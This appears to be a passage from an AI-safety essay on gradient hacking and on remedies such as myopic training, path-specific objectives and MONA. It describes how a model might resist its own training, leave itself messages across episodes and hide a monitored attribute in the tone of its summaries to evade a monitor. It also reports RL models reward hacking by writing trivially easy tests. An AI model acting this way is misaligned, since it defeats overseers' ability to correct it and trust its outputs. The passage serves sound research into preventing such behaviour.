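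Ngo, in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, argues that a model could not prevent changes to itself by deliberately failing when it notices them. If failure begins at a sharp threshold, the gradient contains no information about the threshold until a step crosses it. Training would keep pushing towards the threshold, cross it, bounce back and cross it again. If failure grows gradually, it can balance the push, but then the model is already failing to some degree. Gradient descent would therefore tend to weaken the model's commitment to failing, or its ability to notice changes to itself.

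A small calculation shows the problem with gradual failure. Let $x$ be the strength of a trait that training pushes up, and let $m$ be the strength of the model's tendency to fail as the trait grows. If the training loss is

$$-x+\tfrac12 m x^2,$$

then with $m=1$ the trait settles at $x=1$. At that point the derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $x^2/2=0.5$, so gradient descent also reduces $m$, and the trait starts growing again.

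Now suppose an outer loop adjusts $m$, and the inner loop adjusts only $x$. By the end of a long inner run, $x$ is $1/m$. If the outer loss is the final strength of the trait, its derivative at $m=1$ is $-1$, so the outer loop raises $m$, strengthening the same tendency to fail that ordinary training removes. If the outer loss is the training loss itself, which ends at $-1/(2m)$, its derivative at $m=1$ is $+0.5$, so the outer loop lowers $m$.

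A look-ahead signal can directly reward a model for shaping its updates, but only when doing so lowers the outer loss, so it wouldn't reward protecting an unwanted aim for its own sake. Under a myopic signal, a tendency to shape later updates could survive only as a side effect, for instance if the same weights also supported a useful ability.

Many researchers doubt that a model could hack its gradients under ordinary gradient descent. Each step adjusts every weight connected to the loss, including those that carry out the hack. It gives no credit for later improvements, so the model can't trade a higher loss now for a lower one later. It also uses only first derivatives, so it doesn't account for how changing one weight would alter the effect of another. Meta-gradients credit later improvements and contain second derivatives, which removes the last two obstacles. The case against gradient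 hacking is therefore weaker when an outer loop adjusts the model's own weights.

Attempts to build an example by hand have failed so far. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long discussion at EleutherAI, an open research group, that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. In a comment on Hubinger's post, another researcher reports training a digit classifier to misread one digit as another while keeping the gradients on those images at zero. Fine-tuning on correct labels still fixed the mistake, though the researcher had not tried very hard to prevent this.

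Tamper-resistant training offers indirect evidence, because some fine-tuning attacks still succeed even though its developers control the weights, the data and the optimiser. A model that can influence its updates only through its own computation should find fine-tuning even harder to resist. This argument applies to fine-tuning on data that developers choose. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions produce the data, so a model can prevent training from reinforcing an action by never trying it. Ngo's later post, *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, calls this exploration hacking.

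Hubinger replied to Ngo that a deceptive model would already have almost perfect loss, so it would have to resist only random drift, and failing gradually would be enough for that. Ngo doubts that models will reach such a loss in environments as complex as the real world. The later post also questions whether gradient hacking is a useful category. A model that could gain reward by taking over a data centre, but never does so because it has learned to obey people, would fit the post's definition, although it is only acting on a learned goal.

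Hubinger's remedy is to run transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computation, throughout training instead of only at the end. The tools would have to be efficient enough to use many times.

### Remedies and their costs

One way to remove an unwanted incentive is to block the gradient along the path that carries it. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much performance a model loses when this is done within a single text. Ordinary training adds up the losses at all token positions, so the loss on a later token also affects what the model learns to compute at earlier positions. This rewards preparation for later tokens without any outer loop. The researchers removed the gradient that runs from later losses to earlier positions and called the result myopic training, where "myopic" refers to positions in a text, not training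 steps.

In their artificial task, the model receives a random number $x$ at each position. With probability $p$, its target is the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers; otherwise, it is the current number. Computing $\sin(10x)$ when a number arrives doesn't help with the current target but makes later ones much easier. At $p=1$, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.0074, while myopic training reached 1.26, the same loss as always answering zero.

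At $p=0.01$, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the next ten targets will need the sum. The model still learned to prepare it under ordinary training. Its loss, adjusted for how rarely the sum is needed, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training. On real text, blocking the gradient reduced performance only slightly in models the size of GPT-2, but the effect grew with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. This remedy may therefore reduce performance most in the models that people are most worried about.

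Blocking a gradient has no effect on an outer loop that compares results, because the score still includes every path. The score itself has to change, as it did when Farquhar and colleagues re-ran the news recommender. Their general method, the path-specific objective, compares a candidate action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$. If the score depends on clicks $k$ and on readers' interests $s$, the method uses

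$$U\big(k(a,s(\bar a)),\,s(\bar a)\big),$$

which lets the action affect clicks directly but fixes interests at the values they would have had under the default. Nobody can observe those interests, so the method needs a causal model that can simulate them, as well as a sensible default. An error in the model could leave part of the incentive in place.

Resetting the environment stops an agent's actions from affecting its later training data. Ngo suggests that an agent could make gradient hacking last by leaving itself messages that persist across episodes, and that this becomes much harder if training erases all memory and restores the environment after each episode. But the agent then can't keep notes or learn to manage a project over several sessions, and a full reset is impossible for a system that deals with real people. Context swapping is a less demanding substitute, but it worked only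 in the unit tests.

*MONA* instead keeps the inner loop myopic about rewards. At each step, the agent maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forward-looking approval. In a causal model, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and its current rewards. The latter include the overseer's approval, so the agent may still benefit from misleading the overseer.

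In one experiment, a language model rewrote artificial loan applications as summaries that left out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected each loan from the summary alone. Cash flow gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time, while nationality always did. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It made nearly perfect decisions and rarely triggered the monitor. With MONA, the later decision did not affect the reward for the summary, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.

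In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but very easy tests. This raised the training reward, but the code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA got less training reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

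In MONA, approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When the researchers scored each loan summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone. An outer loop that keeps whichever MONA-trained model gets the best final results might bring the problem back, because it also rewards actions for their outcomes.

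MONA also limits performance, because an agent can't learn a brilliant strategy if its overseer fails to foresee the strategy's value. An example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers. Its developers recommend making each step as large as an overseer can accurately evaluate, and they don't recommend the method for present-day systems.

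Removing the look-ahead signal late in training may not undo its effects. In Stag Hunt, Shcherbinin and colleagues turned off the look-ahead terms after an initial phase so that the agents would settle at an equilibrium of the original game. The agents cooperated in 42.5 per cent of runs, compared with 41.25 per cent when the terms stayed on. Ordinary training preserved the cooperation that the look-ahead signal had produced, and it might also preserve unwanted behaviour.
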